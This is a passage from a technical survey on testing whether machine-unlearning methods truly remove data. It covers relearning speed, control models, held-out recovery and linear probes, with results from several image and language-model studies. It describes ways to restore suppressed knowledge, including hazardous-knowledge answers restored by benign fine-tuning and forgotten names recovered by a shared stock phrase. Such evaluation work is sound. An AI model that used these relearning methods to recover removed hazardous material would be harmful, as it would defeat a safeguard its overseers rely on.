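An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors that shrinks without changing shape. If $Kv = \lambda v$, the part of the error along $v$ decays exponentially from its starting size $e_0$, and the time $t_c$ that it takes to reach a threshold $c$ follows at once:

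$$e_v(t) = e_0\, e^{-\eta\lambda t}, \qquad t_c = \frac{\ln(e_0/c)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ depends on the features, not the labels, and learning is faster when $\lambda$ is larger. The table uses invented eigenvalues for three models, with $\eta = 0.1$, $e_0 = 1$ and $c = 0.1$.

| Starting point | $\lambda$ | Steps to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 2 | 11.5 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 23.0 |
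| Random weights | 0.2 | 115 |

The unlearned model needs about 104 fewer steps than the random network to learn the forget set. The retrained model, which has never trained on the forget set, needs 92 fewer. Only the remaining 11.5 steps could come from the forget set. Comparing the unlearned model only with the random network would overstate the forget set's contribution ninefold.

Relearning speed also depends on the starting error. A model with $\lambda = 1$ that starts at an error of 0.316 also reaches the threshold in 11.5 steps. Its features are no better than the retrained model's, but it starts closer to the threshold.

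### What follows when two models make the same errors

The equation for $e$ contains only the learning rate, the kernel matrix and the errors. Two models trained at the same learning rate therefore relearn identically if they have the same features, and so the same $K$, and make the same error on every forgotten example. If their errors are identical but they relearn at different speeds, their features must differ.

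Having the same average loss is not enough. Take two similar photographs with the kernel matrix

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Networks A and B have the same features and the same loss, but B takes ten times as long to relearn the two photographs. A's output is 0.71 too low on both. Its errors lie along the eigenvector $(1, 1)$, where $\lambda = 2$ because correcting the output on either photograph also reduces the error on the other. A's total error falls to a tenth of its initial value in 11.5 steps. B's output is 0.71 too low on one photograph and 0.71 too high on the other. Its errors lie along $(1, -1)$, where $\lambda = 0.2$ because each correction largely undoes the other. B needs 115 steps for the same reduction.

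Dolgova and colleagues prove an exact result of this kind for a single training step on the head, with any differentiable loss. Take two models that give the same outputs on a set of examples. A step on example $i$ changes the output for example $j$ by an amount proportional to $K_{ij}$ and to $g_i$, the gradient of the loss at output $i$. The outputs agree, so the gradients do too, and only a difference in $K_{ij}$ can drive the models apart. Adding up the squared differences gives

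$$\sum_i \frac{\|F_i - F_i'\|^2}{\eta^2\,\|g_i\|^2} = \|K - K'\|^2,$$

where $F_i$ and $F_i'$ hold the two models' outputs on all the examples after the step on example $i$. The right side is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two kernel matrices. Models that look the same therefore come apart after one step to exactly the extent that their kernel matrices differ.

However, $K$ can differ even when no trace of the forget set remains. Doubling every feature and halving the head's weights to compensate multiplies $K$ by four. The retrained model in the table would then reach the threshold in 5.8 steps instead of 23.0, without containing any new information. An unlearning method can also slow relearning by damaging useful features. Dolgova and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods and found that those whose features differed more from the retrained models' mostly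 also differed more from the retrained models in how well they recovered the forget set. Some recovered more than the retrained models and some less.

### Controls

No single comparison removes every alternative to retention. Each of these deals with a different one.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model with the same recipe | Speed that comes from the retain set or from pretraining | Side effects of unlearning on all later learning |
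| Random start | Material so easy that any network learns it as fast | Transfer |
| Never-seen examples of the same kind | A model that learns everything new quickly | A forget set that happens to be easier |
| Labels or facts that nobody could infer | Answers worked out from the retain set | Familiarity with the format and vocabulary |
| Matched starting errors | A head start | Feature differences from any cause |

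The retrained model is the most important comparison, because it has whatever the retain set and pretraining supply. It needs the same training recipe, since a different training length or weight decay could change the size of the features and so the speed of relearning. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image-generation models. After 50 updates of relearning, every unlearned model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, while every one trained on MNIST produced less. The CelebA result suggests retention. There is no such sign in the MNIST result, though damage from the unlearning could also explain it.

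#### Never-seen examples

To tell whether unlearning has made a network faster or slower at learning in general, the tester needs to compare it with a retrained model on new material as well as on the forget set. Suppose that an unlearned model relearns the forget set in 12 steps and learns comparable new examples in 18, while a retrained model takes 23 and 25. The unlearned model is 11 steps faster on the forget set, but it is also 7 steps faster on the new examples, so only 4 steps of its advantage are specific to the forget set. The subtraction also corrects for a forget set that is easier than the new examples, since the retrained model would learn it faster too.

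In *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into an attack. In each trial, they left five randomly chosen classes out of training and made the network unlearn another class. They trained the network on each candidate class and counted the iterations until it reached 75% accuracy, averaging over four learning rates. An attacker guesses that the classes that reach this accuracy in the fewest iterations are the unlearned ones.

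With retrained networks, the attack was right 50% of the time, which is the chance level expected because these networks were trained on neither the "unlearned" class nor the other five. This also shows that the unlearned classes were not easier to learn on average. With CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, the attack reached 95.5% accuracy against networks that had unlearned with random labels, 87.0% against fine-tuning on the retain set, and 68.8% against SCRUB. The random-label networks had zero accuracy on the unlearned class before the attack, so higher starting accuracy does not explain their result. General learning ability is also a poor explanation for those networks, since it should have helped equally with the never-seen classes.

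#### Forget sets that nobody could infer

Transfer from the retain set helps a model relearn the forget set much less when the forget set's labels are random. For example, if the original model learned dog pictures that were randomly labeled "truck" or "ship", nothing in the retain set predicts which label each picture has. A model retrained only on the retain set should therefore do no better than chance on those labels.

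General features also speed up learning random labels less. When similar pictures share a label, one correction reduces their errors together, as in network A, but when their labels differ, the errors are slow to correct, as in network B. So if an unlearned model learns the random labels much faster than retrained models do, transfer is a less likely reason. It is still possible, because features that separate individual pictures well would help.

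Invented facts do the same for language models, but a model can still be familiar with their format, which helped the retrained model in Lu and colleagues' test score well above zero. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to remove that advantage. It concerns ordinary forgetting, in which a model loses facts while training on others, but the same design would work for unlearning.

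Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and reserved 192 of them for the final comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, met each fact under different conditions in different training runs:

- *Learned*: the training text states the fact.
- *Control*: the text mentions Myrorak in one sentence and zoridium in another, but never connects them.
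- *Wrong*: the text gives Myrorak a different element.

The model then trained on a stream of new facts until it had partly forgotten the old ones. After that, Zhou taught it each correct fact and tracked the log-odds of the right answer among eight candidates. The score is the gain for a learned fact minus the gain for a control fact, each measured from its own starting level.

Learned facts gained 0.177 nats more than control facts, averaged over five points in the first 16 updates, which corresponds to odds about 19% higher. The advantage appeared with all three random seeds. The control facts had the same names, answer words and sentence patterns, so familiarity with those cannot explain the advantage. Practice at answering the particular question is also unlikely to explain it, because in a further set of runs, facts taught with wrong answers showed no advantage over control facts (−0.002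 nats). However, having learned a wrong answer may interfere with learning the right one and cancel a benefit from practice, which weakens this evidence.

#### Matched starting errors

The learned facts in Zhou's experiment still had a head start of about 0.4 nats when relearning began, more than twice the measured advantage. Measuring each gain from its own starting level removes this head start, but the starting level can also affect how quickly a model improves. Zhou therefore estimated the advantage for facts with no measured head start, and it stayed positive with every seed. The estimate partly relies on extrapolation, because there may have been few facts without a head start.

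Zhou had planned a stricter test that would compare the conditions only once their output probabilities were practically the same, meaning no more than 0.03 apart on a standard scale. No usable training run met this limit, and Zhou later found that two models with the same history but different random seeds were already 0.040 apart. The tolerance for matching models should therefore be no tighter than the spread among models retrained with only the seed changed.

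Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by training their copies to match the reference's output probabilities directly. This is a much closer match than an equal average loss, which networks A and B also had.

### When pretraining has already covered similar data

Related pretraining speeds up relearning in every model in the comparison, including the retrained one, so what remains of the forget set makes a smaller difference to relearning time. In the formula, relearning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Suppose that what remains of the forget set adds 1 to the unlearned model's $\lambda$. If the retrained model has $\lambda = 1$, relearning takes 23.0 steps for the retrained model and 11.5 for the unlearned one. If related pretraining has already raised the retrained model to $\lambda = 5$, the times are 4.6 and 3.8 steps. Variation between random seeds could easily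 hide a difference of less than one step, and a test that counts whole epochs would miss it.

In their 2020 experiments, Golatkar and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs, fine-tuned them on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and then tried to make them forget 25 of those images. The comparison was fair because the retrained reference had the same pretraining. Pretraining keeps the weights from moving much, which makes the linear approximation plausible, but it also gives the reference most of the features it needs.

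Earlier learning may have little room to speed up relearning. In Zhou's experiment, the model needed only about four updates to learn entirely new facts to a probability of 90%, so earlier learning could have saved at most about four. The measured saving was about 0.7 of an update, or 18%. Zhou treats this figure as secondary because the new facts were a separate set. The log-odds, recorded after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, gave a finer measure than counting updates to a threshold.

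A small difference in relearning speed may also be correct. If a model has already seen thousands of similar pictures in pretraining, it may have learned very little from a hundred more, which leaves little for unlearning to remove. To check whether the test is instead too weak, the tester can run it on a model that certainly retains the information, such as the original model with one row of its head deleted. If even that model relearns no faster than the retrained ones, a null result for an unlearned model is uninformative in that setting.

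## Relearning some examples and testing on others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the whole forget set teaches it the material again, so any recovered accuracy may not reflect what remained after unlearning. To avoid this problem, the tester fine-tunes the model on only part of the forget set, or only on other data, and then measures accuracy on the forget-set examples left out. The return of performance on these examples is called *held-out recovery*.

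Suppose a model has learned randomly chosen birth years for 100 invented people, and an unlearning method has made it answer wrongly. The tester fine-tunes it on 80 of the years and then asks for the other 20. Those 20 are not in the fine-tuning data and can't be worked out from the 80 that are, so a model that now gives them correctly must have kept them in its weights. Fast learning during fine-tuning could not explain the result.

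Recovery on the other examples is weaker evidence of retention when the examples are photographs, because a network that relearns some pictures of dogs will get better at recognising other dogs, whether or not it ever trained on those other pictures. The tester therefore gives the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the forgotten pictures. Recovery is evidence of retention only to the extent that the unlearned model recovers more than the retrained one.

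### Why relearning some items restores others

It may seem odd that practising some facts can bring back unrelated ones. An early demonstration came from Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They trained a small network on 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary patterns until it could produce the second pattern of each pair from the first. Then they trained it on five new pairs, which damaged the old ones, and finally retrained it on 50 of the old pairs. Early in the retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the 50 that the network was practising. The effect persisted when they retrained only ten pairs. (Their networks had both a slow and a fast weight on each connection, but they note that the analysis applies equally to ordinary weights.)

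Each pair depends on many weights that it shares with many other pairs. Retraining on some pairs pushes these weights back towards their old values, which also improves the model's performance on the others.

A network with a single linear output shows why the help is positive on average. Its answer to an input $a$ is the dot product $w\cdot a$. Suppose the weights $w$ give the right answers to two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and then random noise $g$ disturbs them. The errors are now $g\cdot a$ and $g\cdot b$. A small training step on $a$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,(g\cdot a)\,a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and so changes the output for $b$ by $-\eta\,(g\cdot a)(a\cdot b)$. The squared error on $b$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}(g\cdot b)^2$, falls by about $\eta\,(g\cdot a)(g\cdot b)(a\cdot b)$. If the noise in each weight is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $(g\cdot a)(g\cdot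 b)$ is $\sigma^2(a\cdot b)$, and the average improvement on $b$ is

$$\eta\,\sigma^2\,(a\cdot b)^2.$$

Correcting the output for one input tends to reduce the error on another whether their overlap is positive or negative, because the gain depends on the square of the overlap. When the overlap is positive, the noise tends to push both outputs off in the same direction, and a correction to one carries over to the other. When the overlap is negative, the errors tend to have opposite signs, but the correction also changes sign as it carries over. Inputs at right angles have no overlap, so correcting one does not help the other.

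Training directly on $b$ would improve it by $\eta\sigma^2(b\cdot b)^2$ on average. For random patterns of $n$ zeros and ones, $a\cdot b$ is about $n/4$ and $b\cdot b$ about $n/2$, so practising $a$ helps $b$ about a quarter as much as practising $b$ itself. Hinton and Plaut get the same ratio from the angle between the two directions of steepest descent. If the network practises 50 pairs, each unpractised pair receives 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of help, where one unit is the help a pair gets from being practised itself. Each practised pair receives 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units, so the unpractised pairs start out improving 94% as fast. With ten practised pairs, the figure is 77%.

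The benefit to the held-out pairs shrinks as retraining goes on. Once the model gets the retrained pairs right, they stop producing updates to its weights, and some of the damage to the held-out pairs lies in weight directions that those updates never change.

### A shift that hides many facts at once

Unlearning changes the outputs for many similar examples in a similar way, rather than adding random noise. The easiest way to make this change is often to move the weights along a direction that the examples share, so relearning a few of them can undo most of it.

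A linear model can store yes-or-no facts by giving a score of +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". In this example, each fact's features combine a component shared by all the facts with one unique to that fact, and all the components are equally strong and orthogonal. If unlearning lowers the weight on the shared component by 2, every "yes" fact scores −1 and every "no" fact scores −3, so the model answers "no" to everything.

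Relearning $m$ of the facts until their scores are exact raises the shared weight by $2m/(m+1)$. After ten facts the increase is about 1.8, so a held-out "yes" scores 0.8 and a held-out "no" scores −1.2, which are the right answers again. A model that never learned the facts has nothing stored on the held-out facts' own components, so after training on the same ten facts it gives every held-out fact the same score, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no".

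Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a shared shift of this kind in ordinary fine-tuning that wasn't meant to make the model forget. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, whose answers (home towns, employers and so on) came from separate lists. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from group B's list. Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly returned, although group A never reappeared in the data, and later declined slowly.

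Questions of the same form produce similar internal features, so each update for a new fact also moved the features of the old facts, all in the same direction. This shift favoured answers on group B's list over the correct answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline remained because it came from changes specific to each fact.

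They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. An unlearning method that suppresses many similar answers at once could plausibly cause the same kind of shift, but the experiments did not include unlearning.

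### Recovery without any forgotten examples

The clearest results with a retrained model come from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Their forget set contained 500 images, drawn either from the airplane class (a tenth of its images) or from all classes (one per cent of the dataset). They trained each network for 300 epochs and applied each unlearning method for 100. They then fine-tuned both the unlearned and the retrained networks for ten epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured accuracy on the forgotten images left out of fine-tuning.

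When the forget set consisted of unusual airplanes, the retrained network got slightly under half of the held-out images right. Many unlearned networks scored close to that, so they seemed to have reached the target. Fine-tuning on the retain set, without any forgotten images, then raised several of them to nearly 100% but left the retrained network's accuracy unchanged. The networks that improved included ones unlearned with random labels, SCRUB, and circuit breakers, a method that pushes the internal features of the forgotten examples away from the original model's.

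Unlearning often damages a network, and further training on the retain set repairs some of the damage. But this repair should only bring an unlearned network up to about the accuracy of the retrained network, which is undamaged but never trained on the forgotten images. Repair therefore cannot explain why the unlearned networks reached 100%. They correctly classified images that a good classifier gets wrong unless it has trained on them, so they must have kept something from that earlier training.

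A common check of the outputs did not detect this. Siddiqui and colleagues ran a simple membership inference attack, for which chance accuracy is 50%. It was 51.6% accurate against SCRUB and 55.0% against circuit breakers, compared with 52.2% against the retrained network. Its accuracy was much higher only against random labelling, at 94.8%.

Adding 10 or 100 forgotten airplane images to the fine-tuning data made the retrained network slightly better at classifying the held-out ones, because even unusual airplanes share some features. When the forgotten images were unusual examples from all classes, the retrained network did not improve, since training on an unusual frog helps little with recognizing an unusual truck. Many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100% accuracy.

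The recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test images, which the networks had never trained on. The difference was clearest when the networks retrained on few or no forgotten images. The geometry above suggests that this is because the original weights fitted the retained images closely and unlearning disturbed that fit, so retraining on those images pulls the weights back towards their original values. New images of the same kind would pull less precisely in that direction.

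The pattern was less dramatic on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised the SCRUB network's accuracy on the held-out images from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained network's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB had started 18 points above the retrained network, so much of the failure was already visible from accuracy alone before fine-tuning widened the gap to 30 points.

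### Why typical images show no gap

To choose the unusual images, Siddiqui and colleagues used published consistency scores, which estimate how reliably networks classify an image they have not trained on. They repeated the airplane experiment with the most typical images and with a random selection.

When the forget set contained typical images, the retrained network classified nearly all of them correctly before any fine-tuning. An ordinary side view of an airliner against a blue sky looks like hundreds of others in the retain set, so leaving it out of training makes little difference. Every unlearned network also reached about 100% after fine-tuning, but a network that had never trained on the images would do the same. Randomly selected images gave nearly the same result, because most images in a class are typical.

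Held-out recovery can therefore reveal retention only on examples that a network is less likely to get right if it hasn't trained on them. Suppose a forget set contains 90 typical images and 10 unusual ones. A retrained network that gets all the typical images and half of the unusual ones right scores 95%, while an unlearned network that has kept everything scores 100%. This five-point difference is easy to overlook, but on the unusual images alone the difference is 50 points.

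A null result on randomly chosen images is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning. Whether unlearning succeeded also matters less for those images, since there was little for the method to remove. A network has to memorise unusual images individually, and people may have the most reason to want those removed.

### Distance from the original weights

Some unlearning methods resisted relearning better than others. To find out why, Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights of the original and unlearned networks (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching weights). SCRUB, circuit breakers and random labelling moved the weights only a little, and these networks recovered almost completely. Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted better.

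They also tested *linear mode connectivity*, which asks whether two networks lie in the same low-error region. The test mixes the original weights $w_o$ and the unlearned weights $w_u$ in varying proportions,

$$w(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,w_o + \lambda\,w_u,$$

and measures the accuracy of each mixture as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in between, a barrier separates them. There was a barrier between the original and the retrained network, even though both had started from the same random weights. There was none between the original and the SCRUB network, so further training could presumably slide the SCRUB network back without passing through worse weights.

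Distance was the better predictor of the two. One method deliberately raised the error halfway between the original and the unlearned weights. It created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning poorly on CIFAR-10. (On CIFAR-100 it did much better.)

These findings led to two simple methods that deliberately move the weights. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. The other maximises the distance from the original weights while keeping the error on the retain set low. The table compares the noise method with plain fine-tuning on the retain set under weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. It shows percent accuracy on the unusual CIFAR-10 images before and after fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

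| Unlearning method | Epochs of unlearning | Before | After | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Noise, then fine-tuning | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Noise, then fine-tuning | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight decay needed 100 epochs to offer much resistance to relearning. That took about 2.5 hours, compared with three hours to train the original network. The noise method achieved more in a single epoch but lowered test accuracy by about three points. Even its best result was at least eight points above the retrained network's, which stayed below 50%, so some information about the forgotten images probably survived.

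How far the weights move is only a rough guide to what a network has kept. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights, but the network computes exactly the same outputs and relearns in exactly the same way. Distance predicted resistance to relearning here, probably because these methods changed the weights in ways that also disrupted what they stored. The distance-maximising method was also unreliable, losing its resistance on the larger ResNet-34 when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18.

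### Splitting independent facts in a language model

Deeb and Roger (2024) had applied the same idea to language models a year earlier, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Retraining a large model takes too much compute, so they tried to make the retrained model unnecessary by choosing facts that provide no information about one another.

They define removal with a thought experiment. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the original model would have learned a different year and its weights would be slightly different. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody should be able to tell from the unlearned weights which year the model once learned. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero. The definition only makes sense for details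 that can't be worked out from general knowledge, which is enough to rule out a year like 1200.

Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and four sets of questions:

- years in which major events of the twentieth century took place
- school and university subjects from the MMLU benchmark, grouped into broad categories with little in common
- questions on hazardous knowledge, filtered to remove near-duplicates
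- random birth years for people with random names, which they first had to teach the model

They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions and unlearned all five. Then they fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used multiple-choice questions.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods. One raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on retained data, one scrambles the model's internal activations on the forgotten material, and one trains the model on wrong answers. For each, they calculated a *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. When they limited the damage to other abilities to 5%, every recovery rate was at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did not reliably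 prevent recovery. On the historical years, held-out accuracy still returned after unlearning so severe that the model could only guess on retained questions.

The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so the accuracies themselves are easier to interpret. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one recovers to 62%, the recovery rate is 89%. But a model that guesses at random among four options scores 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 36%.

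Deeb and Roger built a harder case to test whether fine-tuning on four fifths of the facts reverses only a crude kind of hiding, such as a general tendency to get birthdays wrong. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. They also required the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it could not fail on the whole subject. After unlearning, accuracy was 32% on the forgotten birthdays and 72% on the retained ones. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 92%.

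A lack of recovery is weaker evidence that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, relearning some facts might do nothing for the rest, and the test would find no recovery even though every fact was still there. In the yes-or-no model, this would mean there was no shared shift to undo. The design also does not suit skills such as programming, because practising half of a skill teaches the other half.

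### Related subjects and shared sentence patterns

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues studied how loosely the fine-tuning text can be related to the forgotten material and still restore it. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make the small language model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten of TOFU's invented writers, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about the same writers, leaving out every item that mentioned a chosen book. One of these writers, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After relearning only from text about the first title, the model again produced the second. The model recovered the omitted titles in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

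A similar experiment with the Harry Potter books is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the novels and fan discussions, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger. The model could again name her as the character who campaigns for house-elves. But Llama 2 had very probably learned this in pretraining, so a model never fine-tuned on the novels would name her too. The result shows that unlearning suppressed the answer without removing it, but not that anything learned from the forget set survived.

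On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, fine-tuning an unlearned model on general public articles raised the average quality of its answers from 1.27 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale, about its level before unlearning. Part of the rise may come from the model writing fluently again, since its answers after unlearning could be garbled.

Hu and colleagues' most controlled experiment used lists of common first names. The original model learned lists in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", and gradient-based unlearning stopped it from producing the pair. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off just after "Anthony". The table shows how often "Anthony Mark" came back, depending on how many times the pair had appeared in the original data.

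| Fine-tuning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The fine-tuning text never contained "Mark", and the success rate depended on how strongly earlier training had linked the two names. General learning ability or familiarity with lists of names would not produce that dependence.

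Later papers disagree about what makes such text effective. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark from the same research group, reported that text closer in subject to the forgotten material restores more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size. One epoch on a larger set means more weight updates, so the comparison mixed subject matter with the amount of training. When the 2026 paper gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For the Harry Potter questions, even *Lorem ipsum*, meaningless Latin filler text, restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

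They propose that sentence pattern matters more than subject. To test this, they made Llama 2 unlearn ten TOFU authors and chose as targets the questions that ask for an author's full name, such as one about the author born in Kuwait City on a given date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, and another contained full-name questions about authors in the retain set. They measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The full-name questions about retain-set authors scored 0.45 against the targets, and the other questions about the unlearned authors scored 0.23.

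In one comparison, the share of forgotten names that came back was as follows.

| Fine-tuning steps | Other questions, same authors | Full-name questions, different authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

As in the image experiments, the fine-tuning data that worked contained no forgotten examples, while the data that failed nearly contained the answers. One item in the latter states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is the target fact in reverse.

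Yoon and colleagues trace this to a stock phrase that the original answers repeat before giving the name ("The full name of the author born in ... is"). During unlearning, the model's error rose faster on the phrase than on the name, because the phrase occurs in many answers and each one trained the model against it. When the researchers gave the unlearned model the phrase, it supplied the correct name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. The model could still produce the names but could no longer begin the sentence that led to them, and fine-tuning on answers about other authors, which use the same phrase, restored that ability.

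This is the shared shift from the yes-or-no model, with the stock phrase as the shared component. In the unlearned model, the full-name questions also had internal features and gradients much closer to the targets' than those of the questions about the same authors. Training on the full-name questions therefore moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the targets would have.

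In a further experiment on scientific text, training on passages that copied the sentence structure of the forgotten text, with nonsense in place of the key terms, restored much more performance than training on practice questions that copied the structure of the test questions. This counts against familiarity with the test format as an alternative explanation for the recovery.

Form may not be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues also tried other fine-tuning texts in the experiment with first names. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair 9% of the time, no more than gibberish did. Lists of English women's names, which have the right form but don't include "Anthony", restored it 20% of the time. English text ending in "Anthony", which combines the word with a familiar context, restored it every time.

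If unlearning acts mostly on a phrase the examples share, varying that phrase should help. Yoon and colleagues had another language model reword the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. After at least 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, no names returned during fine-tuning, and supplying the stock phrase no longer produced them. But the fine-tuning still used the old full-name pattern, so other text might still bring some of the names back.

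### Which results have a never-exposed control

Recovery of held-out items is evidence of retention only if a model that never learned the forgotten items fails to produce the held-out ones after the same fine-tuning. This *never-exposed* model can be one retrained without the forgotten items or, for facts taught in a late stage of training, the checkpoint from before that stage. Only some of the main experiments include one.

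| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Unlearned model on held-out items | Never-exposed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues, unusual airplanes | Retain set only | From about 50% to nearly 100% | Under 50%, unchanged |
| Deeb and Roger, random birthdays | Four fifths of the birthdays | At least 88% of the original's accuracy | At most 31.2% accuracy |
| Deeb and Roger, the other three sets | Four fifths of the questions | At least 88% of the original's accuracy | None |
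| Hu and colleagues, book titles | Other text about the same authors | Over 70% after light unlearning | None in the main comparison |
| Yoon and colleagues, authors' names | Full-name questions about other authors | Up to 80% | 0% at every step |

The 31.2% accuracy for random birthdays is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Deeb and Roger reported the best result over several learning rates and epochs, which tends to push accuracy above chance even when the model is only guessing. For the historical years and the other sets learned in pretraining, they had no model that had never seen the facts, so the argument depends on the judgement that the facts are independent.

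That judgement can be wrong even for facts about invented people. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested models that had never been trained on the forget set, using a multiple-choice version of TOFU in which each question is about a different person. Fine-tuning on some of the questions significantly raised accuracy on the held-out ones, even though it should have taught the models nothing about them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained only on TOFU's retain set often correctly answers questions about authors in the forget set, including some questions that look impossible to guess.

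Part of the improvement may come from practice with multiple-choice questions. Another likely cause is that a language model invented TOFU's biographies, and their details follow patterns. According to one answer in the dataset, the name Takashi Nakamura was chosen to reflect the author's birthplace, Tokyo. A model that has learned this pattern from other biographies can pick the Japanese name from a list of four without having retained anything about the author.

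A model never exposed to the data could hardly produce the exact full name unprompted. Yoon and colleagues required exactly that, and their retrained model never did it. The same dataset can therefore give a sound test with one kind of question and a misleading one with another, so the never-exposed model has to answer the same questions, in the same format, as the unlearned one.

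## Training a linear probe on an unlearned model

To train a linear probe, the tester keeps the unlearned model's weights fixed and trains a separate classifier on the model's features. Relearning changes the weights, so its result depends partly on how easily they change.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Choose the layer to take features from, usually the last one before the head.
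3. Run the training images through the encoder and store their features. Include the forgotten images, with their original labels.
4. Train a linear classifier on the stored features.
5. Measure its accuracy on new images, separately for the forgotten and the retained classes.
6. Repeat with the original and retrained models, under identical settings.

Let $h_i$ be the stored features of image $i$ and $y_i$ its label. For each of the $K$ classes, the probe has a row of weights $v_c$ and an offset $b_c$. Training solves

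$$\min_{v,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\,v_{y_i}\cdot h_i+b_{y_i}}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{\,v_c\cdot h_i+b_c}}\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\|v_c\|^2 .$$

The fraction is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class, and $\rho$ sets the strength of weight decay. The features are fixed, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum. With enough training, the probe makes the same predictions whatever weights it starts from.

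A probe can show a difference between two models at one layer and almost none at another. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) probed ResNet-18 networks at three depths after removing a CIFAR-10 class. After the first block of layers, the retrained network scored 67.6% and a network fine-tuned on the retain set scored 67.8%. The scores were 76.2% and 82.5% after the second block, and 83.3% and 90.2% at the last features. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which a network can learn from any photographs.

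The tester also needs real, labelled examples of the forgotten class. Dehghani and colleagues therefore treat probe accuracy separately from their recovery test, which uses random feature vectors. The probe measures what someone with the original data could extract from the features.

### Relearning with only the head free

Training a linear probe on the last layer's features is the same as running a relearning test with the encoder frozen and a new head, except that the tester trains until the probe stops improving and reports its accuracy, instead of stopping at a threshold and reporting the time taken to reach it.

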